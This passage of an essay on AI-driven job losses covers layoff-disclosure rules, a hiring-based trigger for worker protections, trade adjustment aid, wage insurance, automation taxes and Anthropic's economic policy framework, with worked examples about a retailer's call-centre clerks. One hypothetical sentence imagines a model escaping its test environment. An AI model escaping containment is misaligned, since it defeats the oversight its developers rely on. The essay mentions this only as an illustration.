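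The two kinds of work compete mainly for money and for the attention of executives and politicians. They compete less for staff, since a labour economist usually can't find a hidden flaw in a model and a machine-learning engineer usually can't redesign unemployment insurance. They may also help each other. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Carlini (2025) places mass job loss and human extinction on one spectrum of harms from increasingly capable AI. Carlini wants people who worry about either one to stop fighting each other and persuade everyone else that AI could go badly. Someone who dismisses extinction as science fiction may still listen to a warning about jobs.

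### Three ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who acts | On what evidence | What falls between |
|---|---|---|---|
| One framework for all harms | The developer's safety team | Tests before release and records of how customers use the model | Losses caused by many employers at once, and slow harms that urgent dangers push off the agenda |
| Separate safety and economic frameworks within a company | Safety staff handle dangerous capabilities, and economists handle jobs | Tests of models for the first, and usage records and unemployment figures for the second | Harms that are neither catastrophic nor economic, such as loneliness among users of companion apps |
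| Governments handle these harms | Legislatures, labour departments and regulators | Employment surveys, payroll data and layoff notices | Design choices inside companies, and workers in other countries |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to merge their ethics and safety teams, which would suit a single framework. A merged team could notice that a reduction in errors was about to make thousands of clerks replaceable. But if the team learned on the same morning that a model had escaped from its test environment and that clerical hiring had fallen by 3%, it would rightly deal with the escape first, and there might be another emergency the next week. Even if the team found time for the clerks, it would have little power to help them.

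Anthropic is closer to the second arrangement. TechNews' *如果 AI 終使失業率高達 25% 怎麼辦？* (2026) ("What if AI eventually pushes unemployment as high as 25%?") describes Anthropic's economic policy framework, which is based on the unemployment rate, and reports that the company pledged $350 million for research and policy design. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) describes the $200 million as an initial commitment to a research fund. Dario Amodei also called for better data on displacement, incentives to preserve employment and, if demand for labour falls more permanently, measures such as a universal basic income.

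This gives economists time to study job losses without competing with every security emergency. But research grants don't require Anthropic to change a product, and Amodei's proposals leave most of the remedies to the government. The missing jobs for young people in exposed occupations would also hardly change the unemployment rate, so a framework triggered by a large rise in unemployment would overlook them.

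Governments have the strongest claim to handle lost wages, because voters can remove them and they can tax those who gain from AI. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) offers policymakers a framework of "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts" for supporting workers. Even Hazra and colleagues, who want AI safety to prioritise AI's effects on work, rely largely on governments for better unemployment insurance, retraining and rules on training data. They also warn that large AI companies could gain too much influence over those rules. A labour department may see only a fall in hiring, while AI developers' records show which tasks employers have started giving to AI.

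Responsibility is best divided by what each party can change. A developer's safety rules should cover harms that it can reduce by redesigning a product, such as when a companion app profits from keeping lonely people awake, and the developer should share its usage records with the government. The government should deal with the wages that workers lose to AI. Neither rule does much for call-centre workers in Manila, because their government may not have the developer's records or receive taxes from it.

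## What would oversight look like when nothing is broken?

Testing will often reveal a malfunction, but a system that works as intended passes its tests, and the harm appears only after customers have started using it. If the harm is lost wages, a government can't do much about it until it knows who is losing them and why.

### Why a test cannot find the harm

Suppose the retailer's customer-service system settles 95% of complaints correctly in its developer's tests. That score is the same however quickly call centres adopt the system, but the number of dismissals depends on the pace. The country has 1,000 call centres with 400 clerks each, and about 30% of clerks leave voluntarily each year. If every call centre switches to the system within a year, 120,000 clerks leave anyway and employers dismiss the other 280,000. If the switch takes ten years at an even pace, voluntary departures cover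 all the cuts for the first seven years, and employers dismiss only about 48,000 people over the decade.

Rougeot writes in *Will AI take everyone's job?* that laboratory tests may settle whether an AI system can teach or sell, but that its effect on jobs will come from millions of separate decisions about whether to use it. Other harms also depend on the setting. Testing ShotSpotter's microphones could not have shown that police would take longer to answer other emergency calls in Chicago, because the delay depended on how many officers the city had. In its summary of Hoffmann's study, CSET warns that safeguards aimed only at models could miss integration harms in particular.

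Waiting for evidence also has a drawback. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. New York's experience with containers fits this well. In the late 1950s the city could still have planned for the loss of its factories, but almost nobody expected it. By the time the factories were closing, much of the cargo had moved to New Jersey, and New York had little chance of getting it back.

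The dilemma applies to software even though a developer can change a model overnight, because the retailer's staffing is harder to reverse. A month after closing its call centre, the retailer could probably rehire most of the clerks. Five years later, they have other jobs or have retired, and hardly anyone at the company remembers how to run a call centre. Collingridge preferred choices whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct easily, and he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

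### What impact assessments have achieved

Most existing tools rely on forecasts. The best known is the environmental impact statement, which comes from the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. A US federal agency must study the environmental effects of its plans before it acts. Unless a plan falls into an exempt category, the agency usually starts with a short assessment. If the effects could be significant, it writes a full statement comparing the plan with alternatives. It publishes a draft, answers comments and then decides. Opponents can sue if it skips a step or ignores an important effect. But the Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 that an agency may choose the more damaging option, provided it has studied the damage.

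The process makes plans public, and the threat of a lawsuit gives agencies a reason to fix problems early. It is also slow. The White House found that full statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and in 2023 Congress set a general limit of two years. The forecasts are not especially reliable either. In 1987, Paul Culhane and colleagues compared a sample of them with what had actually happened and found that many were too vague to be clearly right or wrong.

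This law would not help the clerks. It covers only federal actions, such as permits and funding, and under White House rules from 1978, economic or social effects alone did not require a statement. Some New York legislators want an equivalent for jobs, as the activists who sued the University of California wanted one for farm machinery research. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, a proposed New York workforce stabilization act would require certain businesses to assess an AI system's impact before using it and send the results to the state labour department.

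The EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain high-risk AI systems. The requirement applies mainly to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. Before using a system, these organizations must describe how they will use it, whom it could affect, how it could harm those people, who will supervise it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then send the results to a regulator.

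A European agency that rationed home care by algorithm, as Arkansas did, would therefore have to consider disabled people who lost hours of care even when the formula worked properly. The retailer would not have to do an assessment, because it is a private shop and its refund system isn't high-risk. The assessment requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone it until 2 December 2027, so it has no track record yet.

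The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the wider effects of technology, and closed it in 1995. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the work. Staff typically spent a year or two on a major study. They consulted outside experts and people with a stake in the outcome, then set out options without recommending one. The office published about 750 reports, including studies of factory automation in 1984 and office automation in 1985.

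The office had no power over companies, and its influence on Congress is hard to measure. In 1986 it published a study of advance notice for workers whose plants were closing. Two years later Congress passed the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which introduced the 60-day notice rule for mass layoffs. Unions had campaigned for such a law for years, so the study wasn't the only reason it passed. Critics complained that many of the office's reports came too late to affect votes, and some Republicans thought it favoured Democrats. After winning both houses, the Republicans abolished the office, which saved about $22 million a year.

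### Asking employers what AI did

Efforts to track AI's effect on jobs now start with the WARN Act. In March 2025, New York added a question to the form that employers file before mass layoffs under the state's own version of the act. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then name the technology. *New York WARN Act* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that more than 160 companies had filed notices by May 2026 and none had ticked the box. In December, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no notices that cited AI.

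If the 160 companies answered accurately, the rule that applies to drug trials would give 95% confidence that automation contributes to fewer than about 2% of such layoffs (3/160). But Giella also cites figures from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, showing that American employers blamed AI for 142,393 (21%) of the cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, since Challenger counts jobs across the whole country and a few large companies could account for many of them. Some companies may also exaggerate AI's role to impress investors. According to Brookings, critics call this "AI washing". Even so, a rate of zero in New York is hard to believe.

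Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". National Law Review points out that New York never amended the underlying law. Employers may therefore not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only cause.

Even a truthful answer can mislead. If the retailer had outsourced its call centre and cancelled the contract after buying its AI system, the outside company could honestly report that it dismissed 400 clerks because it had lost a contract, without mentioning the AI system.

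Two other states have gone further than New York. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required layoff notices to address whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September, will require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs from July 2027, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged.

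None of these notices covers people whom employers never hire, so a company that stops recruiting clerks doesn't have to file one. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, told a Senate subcommittee that data on young workers in fields exposed to AI fit slower hiring better than layoffs (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts*, 2026).

New York's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would fill this gap. Publicly traded companies and those with more than 50 employees would have to estimate each year how many people AI had displaced, how many they had hired because of it, and how many vacant posts they had left unfilled because of it. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), sets a penalty of up to $500 a day for not reporting, which the state would reduce or waive if the company complied within 90 days of a warning.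 A company that never complied would pay at most $182,500 a year, slightly less than the retailer saves in a week.

The Business Council of New York State opposes the bill and calls the annual report "intensive" in its memo, *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*. Legislators were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to act on the bill in early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

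Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. Under the bill, major companies and federal agencies would report AI's effects on their staff, and the Department of Labor would publish quarterly figures on layoffs, hiring and retraining, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses* (2025). House members introduced their own version in June 2026, but the proposal was still not law in early December. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts it among six bills on the subject introduced in the year to March 2026.

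Another of the six, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would add questions about AI to federal surveys and require disclosure in mass layoffs. Palagashvili also suggested adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file. This seems more promising than asking companies about their motives, since managers know how many people they employ in each job but may not know whether they left a post empty because of AI or a bad quarter.

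### Brakes, steers and gradual change

Governments can also try to influence how quickly employers replace people. The June 2026 report from Brookings calls measures that slow automation "brakes" and measures that influence the choices of employers and workers "steers". (Its other two categories, buffers and shifts, deal largely with income support and sharing the wealth that AI creates.)

Brakes are meant to buy time without discouraging AI use in general. In 2025 Illinois banned AI from replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals. Several states have followed California in requiring human judgement in sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer will pay for treatment. Brookings is cautious about how many livelihoods these laws could protect, because they often aim to protect patients and the public, and relatively few people make such decisions for a living.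 One doctor could also approve hundreds of an AI system's recommendations a day, which might satisfy the law while employing very few people.

A New York bill would slow displacement more broadly. LegiPlex's *Automation Displacement Protection Act* says employers would have to give at least 90 days' notice before displacing workers through automation, then either keep them on for a 90-day transition, pay them the equivalent, or provide retraining. At $30,000 a year, 90 days' pay for the retailer's 400 clerks comes to about $3 million, less than a third of what the retailer saves in a year. The retailer would probably still dismiss the clerks, but they would lose their jobs later and have more money to live on.

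Governments could steer workers, for example by drawing young people into nursing and the building trades, which are short of staff. They could also steer employers by using taxes or their own purchasing to favour what Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call pro-worker technologies, which make human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. But the same product can either help workers do more or reduce the number of workers needed. A system that drafts replies for clerks to check may let the retailer answer more complaints with the same staff, or the same number of complaints with half the staff.

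New York legislators have also proposed taxing companies that replace workers with machines, or denying them subsidies. A gentler approach would reward companies that replace workers gradually. American unemployment insurance already does this to some extent, because employers whose former staff claim more benefits generally pay higher contributions. A government could go further and pay companies that reduce their staff only by not replacing people who leave.

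If the retailer did this and 30% of its clerks left each year, it would have 400 clerks in the first year, 280 in the second and 96 in the fifth. Over five years it would spend about $33 million on wages that it could have saved by dismissing everyone at once. In the earlier example, immediate dismissal cost the clerks $20 million after subtracting their earnings in other jobs. Unless the remaining clerks did something useful that the AI system couldn't, the retailer would spend less by dismissing them and paying them the $20 million.

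Rewarding gradual change would also encourage hiring freezes, which may already be keeping young people out of occupations exposed to AI. Clerks who already have jobs would keep them longer, but 22-year-olds would find no vacancies. A government could reward only companies that keep hiring some beginners, but those companies would then shrink more slowly and need a bigger reward.

### A threshold for an office agent

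A government could instead let employers adopt AI freely and act only when measured losses pass a set level. Some American bills already contain automatic triggers. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped. A trigger tied to a single occupation could take effect before the national rate moved.

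Suppose a developer releases an office agent, an AI system that writes letters, keeps records and arranges meetings. Before the release, employers hire 100,000 office clerks a quarter, along with 200,000 people in otherwise similar occupations whose work the agent can't do. A labour agency uses the developer's records to track how many employers have adopted the agent, and payroll records to track hiring. If employers hire *C* clerks and *O* people in the other occupations in a given quarter, the relative fall in clerks' hiring is:

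1 − (*C* / 100,000) / (*O* / 200,000)

The law sets its threshold at a relative fall of 15% for two quarters in a row, with at least 25% of employers using the agent.

| Quarter after release | Employers using the agent | Clerks hired | Others hired | Relative fall | Past the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 98,000 | 200,000 | 2% | No |
| 2 | 12% | 80,000 | 164,000 | 2% | No |
| 3 | 22% | 84,000 | 190,000 | 12% | No |
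| 4 | 31% | 80,000 | 196,000 | 18% | Not yet, as this is the first quarter above 15% |
| 5 | 38% | 76,000 | 200,000 | 24% | Yes |

In the second quarter, a brief recession cuts hiring of clerks by a fifth. Hiring falls almost as much in the other occupations, so the measure hardly changes. By the fifth quarter, hiring has recovered in the other occupations but not for clerks.

Passing the threshold triggers three duties. The developer has to tell the agency which tasks and industries use the agent most. Employers with more than 50 staff have to report posts they leave empty and give clerks 120 days' notice instead of 60. The government has to provide retraining places and extra income support for clerks. The agent stays on sale throughout, and the duties lapse after four quarters below the threshold. If the retailer's clerks were covered, the extra 60 days would give each of them about $5,000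 in pay and cost the retailer about $2 million.

The rule could still go off for the wrong reason. It allows for a recession that affects everyone, but not for a rise in interest rates that hits offices especially hard. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* adds that exposed occupations may also differ from the rest in how much tariffs affect them or how much they rely on immigrants. False alarms could also happen by chance. If each of 40 occupations had an independent 5% risk of a false alarm in any year, the agency would have an 87% chance of at least one that year (1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>). Claudia Sahm's recession indicator, which uses rises in the unemployment rate, signaled a recession in the summer of 2024, but none followed.

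A trigger based on what AI can do would give earlier warning, but probably more false alarms. In a widely cited study, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the chance of automation at 97% or more for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation work. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) reports that employment in these occupations instead grew by 19% in the seven years after the study appeared. This is a good reason to make the first duties light enough that a false alarm does little harm.

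Waiting for hiring data has the opposite problem. By the end of the fifth quarter, employers have hired 57,000 fewer clerks than the comparison predicts. If the agency needs another quarter to process the figures and hiring stays as low, the shortfall passes 80,000 before any duty begins. Annual reports would be even slower. Under New York's reporting bill, companies would report by 1 March on the previous calendar year, and the state would have 120 days to publish its findings. If a company decided in January not to replace a clerk, the public might not learn of it for almost 18 months.

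Companies could also avoid the rule. An employer that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers leaves no usage records with a developer, so recorded adoption could stay below 25% while hiring of clerks collapsed. To catch this, the agency could investigate any large fall in hiring, regardless of recorded usage. Employers might also rename their clerks "coordinators" or move them to contractors with fewer than 50 staff. Payroll records are harder to manipulate than a checkbox, but officials would still have to check job titles.

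Moving abroad is harder to prevent. If longer notice makes clerks more expensive to employ, a company may open its next office in another country and use the agent there. The fall in domestic hiring could still reach the threshold, but the agency would have no authority over the new office. A single state would have even more trouble keeping employers, just as New York City lost cargo to New Jersey. The rule would also miss job losses overseas. If an American retailer replaced a call centre in Manila with an agent, American payroll records would not show the lost jobs.

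### Would oversight have held up the container?

Sceptics of such oversight can point to the shipping container. If Malcom McLean had needed an impact statement before the *Ideal-X* could sail in April 1956, and it had taken the recent average of four and a half years, the ship would have left Newark in October 1960. Railways and rival shipping lines would have had a strong incentive to prolong the delay in court, while customers kept paying for slow, expensive break-bulk shipping. The study might well have missed the largest losses, since even Benjamin Chinitz, the economist who studied New York's freight, did not foresee what would happen to the city's factories.

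This is a strong objection to making companies wait for approval, or to any other rule that would keep a useful product off the market for years, but a much weaker one to duties that begin after release. In October 1960, the month the imaginary impact statement would have been ready, the West Coast dockers signed their agreement on mechanisation. It let employers bring in machines immediately as long as they paid into the dockers' fund, so it protected the dockers without delaying the cargo.

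The office agent's threshold works similarly, although the dockers' union could negotiate before the losses came, while the clerks would have to wait for the data. The threshold also protects only the occupations that somebody has thought to monitor. An agency set up in 1956 to monitor hiring on New York's docks would have noticed the dockers' losses fairly soon, but would have had no reason to collect figures on the garment workers a few miles away.

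## How can people who lose be compensated?

An agency monitoring New York's garment workers could have shown that they were losing work to container shipping, but someone would still have had to compensate them. The online retailer and its customers could repay the 400 clerks' $20 million loss and still come out ahead, but nothing obliges them to. The clerks, like the tomato pickers, lack the power that the dockers used to win compensation.

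The longest-running American attempt to pay people in this position is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, traces its history for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, and asks what it implies for AI.

### Sixty years of aid for trade's losers

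President Kennedy wanted to cut tariffs and promised to help the people the cuts hurt. Under a 1962 law, a worker could receive up to 75% of her old wage for a year, counting ordinary unemployment insurance, and another 26 weeks of payments if she was in training. But she had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of her dismissal. In the first six years, officials received 26 applications and approved none.

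In 1974 Congress loosened the rules of the programme, which unions called "burial insurance", and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then cut the payments and judged claims more strictly. Officials approved 81% of claims in 1980 but fewer than 15% in each of the next two years.

The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme was still small when Chinese imports surged. Leibenluft cites an estimate that this competition eliminated up to two million American jobs, and compares it with the programme's coverage of about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, when fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and it now serves only workers who qualified before then.

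Proving why workers lost their jobs would be even harder in a similar programme for AI. Customs agencies record imports, but often only a manager knows why a company closed a call centre. None of the 160 companies that filed layoff notices in New York ticked the box for automation, so a fund that relied on that box would have paid their workers nothing. Leibenluft asks whether it makes sense to sort displaced workers by cause. In 1973, Richard Nixon proposed phasing out the trade programme and paying better unemployment benefits to everyone, which would have removed the need to establish whether trade had caused a layoff.

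Governments also have a selfish reason to pay. Leibenluft cites the political scientist Yotam Margalit, who found that in the 2004 election, the incumbent party lost more votes over job losses to foreign competition than over other job losses. The effect was larger where officials had turned down more of the workers who applied for help.

### Does retraining work?

For decades, most evaluations of the programme were discouraging. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica estimated that the programme cost society $53,802 more per participant than it brought in, largely because people earned little while they trained. But many participants finished their courses during the Great Recession, and they may have differed from the comparison group in ways the data didn't capture.

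Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, got around that last problem. The Department of Labor assigned each application to an investigator, and some investigators were much more lenient than others. Two similar groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of approval by luck.

Suppose a strict investigator approves 50 of 100 workers and a lenient one approves 70 of another 100. If the lenient investigator's group earns $1 million more in total over the next ten years, the 20 extra approvals are the likely reason, and each was worth $50,000. Hyman applied a more elaborate version of this reasoning to about 300,000 workers.

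Workers approved for the retraining programme gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. A third of the gain came from higher wages, and the rest from working more. In the places with the highest unemployment, the programme also made people much more likely to move away or change industry.

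By the tenth year, the two groups had the same annual income. The gain faded only in states where courses were short, and Hyman suspects that those courses taught skills that soon went out of date. He estimates the programme's annual rate of return at between 0% and 9.1%, and considers this a lower bound because some approved workers never took up the aid.

Skills could go out of date faster with AI. A machinist who retrained as a bookkeeper in 2003 no longer had to compete with Chinese factories, but a clerk who spends two years training as a paralegal may find by graduation that a newer AI model does most of that job.

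### Paying people to take a worse job

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference if their new job pays less than their old one, so they have a reason to take the new job instead of waiting for a better-paid one. Under the trade programme, workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead of training.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit to measure the effect. A worker who loses her job just after turning 50 should have much the same prospects as one who loses it just before. The rules for disability insurance also change at 50, however, so they subtracted the same age difference among workers whose applications to the trade programme had failed:

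effect = (*Y*<sub>over 50</sub> − *Y*<sub>under 50</sub>)<sub>approved</sub> − (*Y*<sub>over 50</sub> − *Y*<sub>under 50</sub>)<sub>refused</sub>

A study using records on 76,500 workers found that access to wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, though this advantage was gone after four. Over those four years, workers just too young to qualify earned $68,630, and eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, mainly because they went back to work sooner. Extra taxes and savings on unemployment benefits more than covered the cost to the government.

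Few social programmes pay for themselves, so the result deserves some caution. Trials in Canada and Germany found much weaker effects, though both schemes were harder to use. The Canadian one, for example, required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. *Wage Insurance* (2024), the researchers' summary for the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics, warns that employers might offer lower wages if many applicants had a subsidy. And if a 51-year-old gets a job that a 49-year-old would otherwise have taken, the study counts a gain even though no more people are in work. That matters little for a small programme but could matter a lot if AI left too few jobs for everyone who wanted one.

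### What one clerk would receive

A 55-year-old clerk who earned $30,000 a year at the retailer and immediately finds a shop job for $20,000 would lose $50,000 over five years. According to the Century Foundation, a think tank, wage insurance covers half of the gap in pay for two years, up to a total of $10,000, for people earning no more than $50,000. She would get $5,000 a year, reaching the maximum.

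If she chose training instead, the government would pay for a two-year course and give her extended unemployment insurance of about $15,000 a year, the average in Hyman's study.

| What she does | Earnings over five years | Payments to her | Loss compared with her old job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shop job without help | $100,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Takes the shop job with wage insurance | $100,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
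| Trains for two years, then earns $20,000 a year | $60,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Trains for two years, then earns $27,000 a year | $81,000 | $30,000 | $39,000 |

Wage insurance covers a fifth of her loss. Training leaves her slightly better off than wage insurance, but only if it restores most of her old wage. A clerk of 30 would have longer to benefit from a better job, provided the new skill kept its value. (The table leaves out taxes and a credit that once paid 72.5% of participants' health insurance premiums.)

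A clerk dismissed in December 2026 would get neither, because the programme has lapsed and never covered automation. Ordinary unemployment insurance replaces about half of a worker's pay for up to 26 weeks in most states. In her case that comes to $7,500, and the payments would stop when she took the shop job.

Workers with long service can lose far more. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at Brookings, estimates that after losing a job they typically earn 15–25% less for the rest of their working lives, a total loss of about $220,000. The maximum wage insurance payment would cover less than 5% of that.

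### Should governments tax automation?

A levy could make the retailer pay for its clerks' losses. The retailer handles two million complaints a year, so a charge of $2 on each one that AI settles would raise $4 million a year, or $20 million over five years, which equals the clerks' losses. Each complaint would then cost the retailer $3 instead of $1. Clerks cost $6 per complaint, so the retailer would still automate and save $6 million a year.

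Economic arguments support such a tax even if the clerks receive none of the money. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, each task a firm automates costs its rivals $31.50 in sales, and a tax of that size would make the firm take their loss into account. Existing taxes may instead encourage automation. In 2020 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that American taxes took 25.5–33.5% of the return to labour but only about 5% of the return to software and equipment. An employer might therefore replace a worker with a machine that is no cheaper before tax.

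The classic argument against taxing the things firms use to produce other things comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government can do better by letting firms produce as much as possible and then taxing what people earn and spend, because taxes on what firms use in production shrink total output. One of the conditions is that the government can set taxes on earnings and spending freely, which no real government can.

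*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, suggests taxing robots only while the workforce includes people who trained for routine jobs and are too old to switch. In their model, the best tax is zero once those workers retire, because younger people have chosen their careers with robots in mind. This fits the history of the telephone operators, since the young people who would once have taken those jobs mostly found other work. The model is less applicable if AI keeps moving into the occupations that young people choose instead.

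In practice, the hardest part is deciding what to tax. A charge on all AI use would hit a school that gives its pupils an AI tutor as well as a retailer that closes its call centre. A tax set as a percentage of the price would raise less as the price fell. If competition cut the price of settling a complaint from $1 to 10 cents, a 200% tax would raise 20 cents per complaint instead of $2, although just as many clerks would be out of work. A retailer could also avoid the tax by running a free model on its own computers.

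Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) argues that governments may need to change their taxes because they tax wages more heavily than income from capital. Suppose the rates are 30% and 15%, and an economy produces $100, of which $60 goes to wages and $40 to owners. The government collects $24. If AI raises output to $120 but wages fall to $30, it collects only $22.50, just as more people need help. General taxes on capital gains or spending could close that gap without governments having to define automation.

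Politicians differ on how to spend the money. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, argues in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (The American Prospect, 2026) that taxes on AI should fund a mass employment programme.

### Giving everyone a share

Governments could also give people a stake in the companies that profit from AI. The US government has begun opening investment accounts for children at birth. Anthropic wants the government to extend them to young adults and to workers in occupations exposed to AI, let people spend the money on retraining or moving, and allow the accounts to hold shares in AI companies.

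The accounts would do little for anyone who loses a job soon, as Anthropic acknowledges. At a real return of 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $7,000 in 40 years but only $1,276 in five. Even a very large fund pays modest dividends. Alaska's fund, which invests the state's oil revenue, held more than $100,000 per resident in 2025 but paid each only $1,000 that year, partly because the state also uses the fund to pay for public services.

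A universal basic income would reach people immediately. At $1,000 a month, it would more than replace the $10,000 a year that the clerk loses, but a programmer whose pay fell from $150,000 to $60,000 would recover only 13% of the loss. It would cost about $3.2 trillion a year for 270 million adults, and most of the money would go to people who had lost nothing.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* mentions Sam Altman's interest in basic income. Altman, of OpenAI, helped fund a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* warns that a welfare state for a world without work would create the underclass it was meant to prevent. The trial offers only weak support for this, but participants knew the payments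 would end and might have cut their hours more if the payments had been permanent.

Gene Sperling, who ran the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, objects in *On AI* (2026) that equal payments to everyone would probably crowd out spending on new jobs. He also argues that full employment, unlike such payments, gives workers the bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

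### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

The most detailed proposal from an AI company is the framework Anthropic published in June 2026. In it, Anthropic admits that some displacement "may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology", which is unusual for a developer to say about its own product and describes harm from AI working as intended. Anthropic says it is trying to prevent or minimise displacement but also has a responsibility to prepare for it.

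The framework starts with measures for any scenario. Governments would collect better data, require AI developers and other firms to report on AI use and its effects on staff, set up a unit to track those effects, and modernise the computer systems that pay unemployment benefits. Many of these systems could not handle the number of claims during the pandemic. The other measures depend mainly on the unemployment rate.

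| Unemployment | What the government would do | What the clerk might get |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Expand capital accounts, offer wage insurance and training grants, make licensed occupations easier to enter, and give tax credits to firms that move staff into new roles | Part of the gap between her old and new pay, or a course linked to an employer |
| About 10% | Extend unemployment insurance automatically, help the worst-hit industries, pay people whose benefits have run out, and regulate the pace of displacement | Income support for longer, and perhaps a later dismissal |
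| Above historical peaks | Support incomes for years, find new taxes, create more public work in fields such as care, and consider a basic income or a public fund that owns AI shares | A payment that depends less and less on her old wage |

Anthropic does not yet recommend particular taxes or transfers for the worst case. At 10%, though, it would support rules that slow displacement, provided they apply to every firm.

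The thresholds leave a large gap. Unemployment was 4.3% when the framework appeared, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic would pay an income to new entrants who can't find work only if unemployment reached 10%, which would take almost ten million more unemployed people. A 22-year-old who can't find a job in 2027 might get a training place and a small capital account. Anthropic also says governments should watch wages, underemployment and participation, but it sets no thresholds for them.

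Anthropic has pledged $350 million for research and fellowships, not compensation. According to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, $200 million will pay for tests of policies and $150 million for a fellowship programme for people early in their careers. If a million people lost their jobs, $350 million would come to $350 each, against losses of perhaps $50,000 each. Good trials could still be worth far more than they cost, as the wage insurance study suggests. Anthropic also says it is willing to help fund the policies it recommends and to pay its "fair share", but it does not name a figure.

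Anthropic has an obvious interest in these proposals. Fortune reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both moving towards selling shares to the public, and a promise that the government can look after displaced workers makes Anthropic's product easier to defend. Letting millions of capital accounts hold AI shares could also raise demand for Anthropic's shares, unless the company gave them away. But rules on the pace of displacement and taxes on AI use would probably cost it money. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* dismissed the framework as "a concept of a plan". OpenAI has also published policy proposals. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* warns that the real political backlash against AI has not yet begun.

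### The case for an ordinary welfare state

In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026), Matt Bruenig, who runs the left-wing People's Policy Project, thinks the search for new policies is unnecessary. He points out that Americans already go from having a job to not having one more than 60 million times a year. Children, pensioners and carers also need an income without a wage. Countries know how to provide for all these people, through generous unemployment benefits and universal health care, child care, education and child allowances. He argues that AI makes this easier because a more productive economy has more to share.

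He also doubts that a few AI companies will capture most of the gains, since customers can choose among hundreds of competing models, some of them free. If he is right, a special tax on AI developers would raise little, because the savings would go to retailers and shoppers. Ordinary taxes on profits, incomes and spending would reach those savings.

Losing a job costs workers less in some countries. In Denmark, unemployment insurance pays low-paid members up to 90% of their old wage for up to two years. The People's Policy Project (2023) adds that Nordic wages differ less from job to job, so people who change jobs stand to lose less pay. Universal benefits also avoid two problems that made the trade programme fail, because nobody has to prove why their job disappeared and young people who never had a job still qualify.

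The cost looks manageable unless unemployment becomes extreme. Paying ten million people $20,000 each would cost $200 billion a year, less than 1% of American GDP. But a uniform benefit reduces hardship without restoring what a well-paid worker lost, and legislators have to vote for it. Trade Adjustment Assistance was a modest programme with bipartisan origins, and Congress still let it expire. Bruenig's editor at The Argument says in the introduction that whether the country will act is "another matter entirely".

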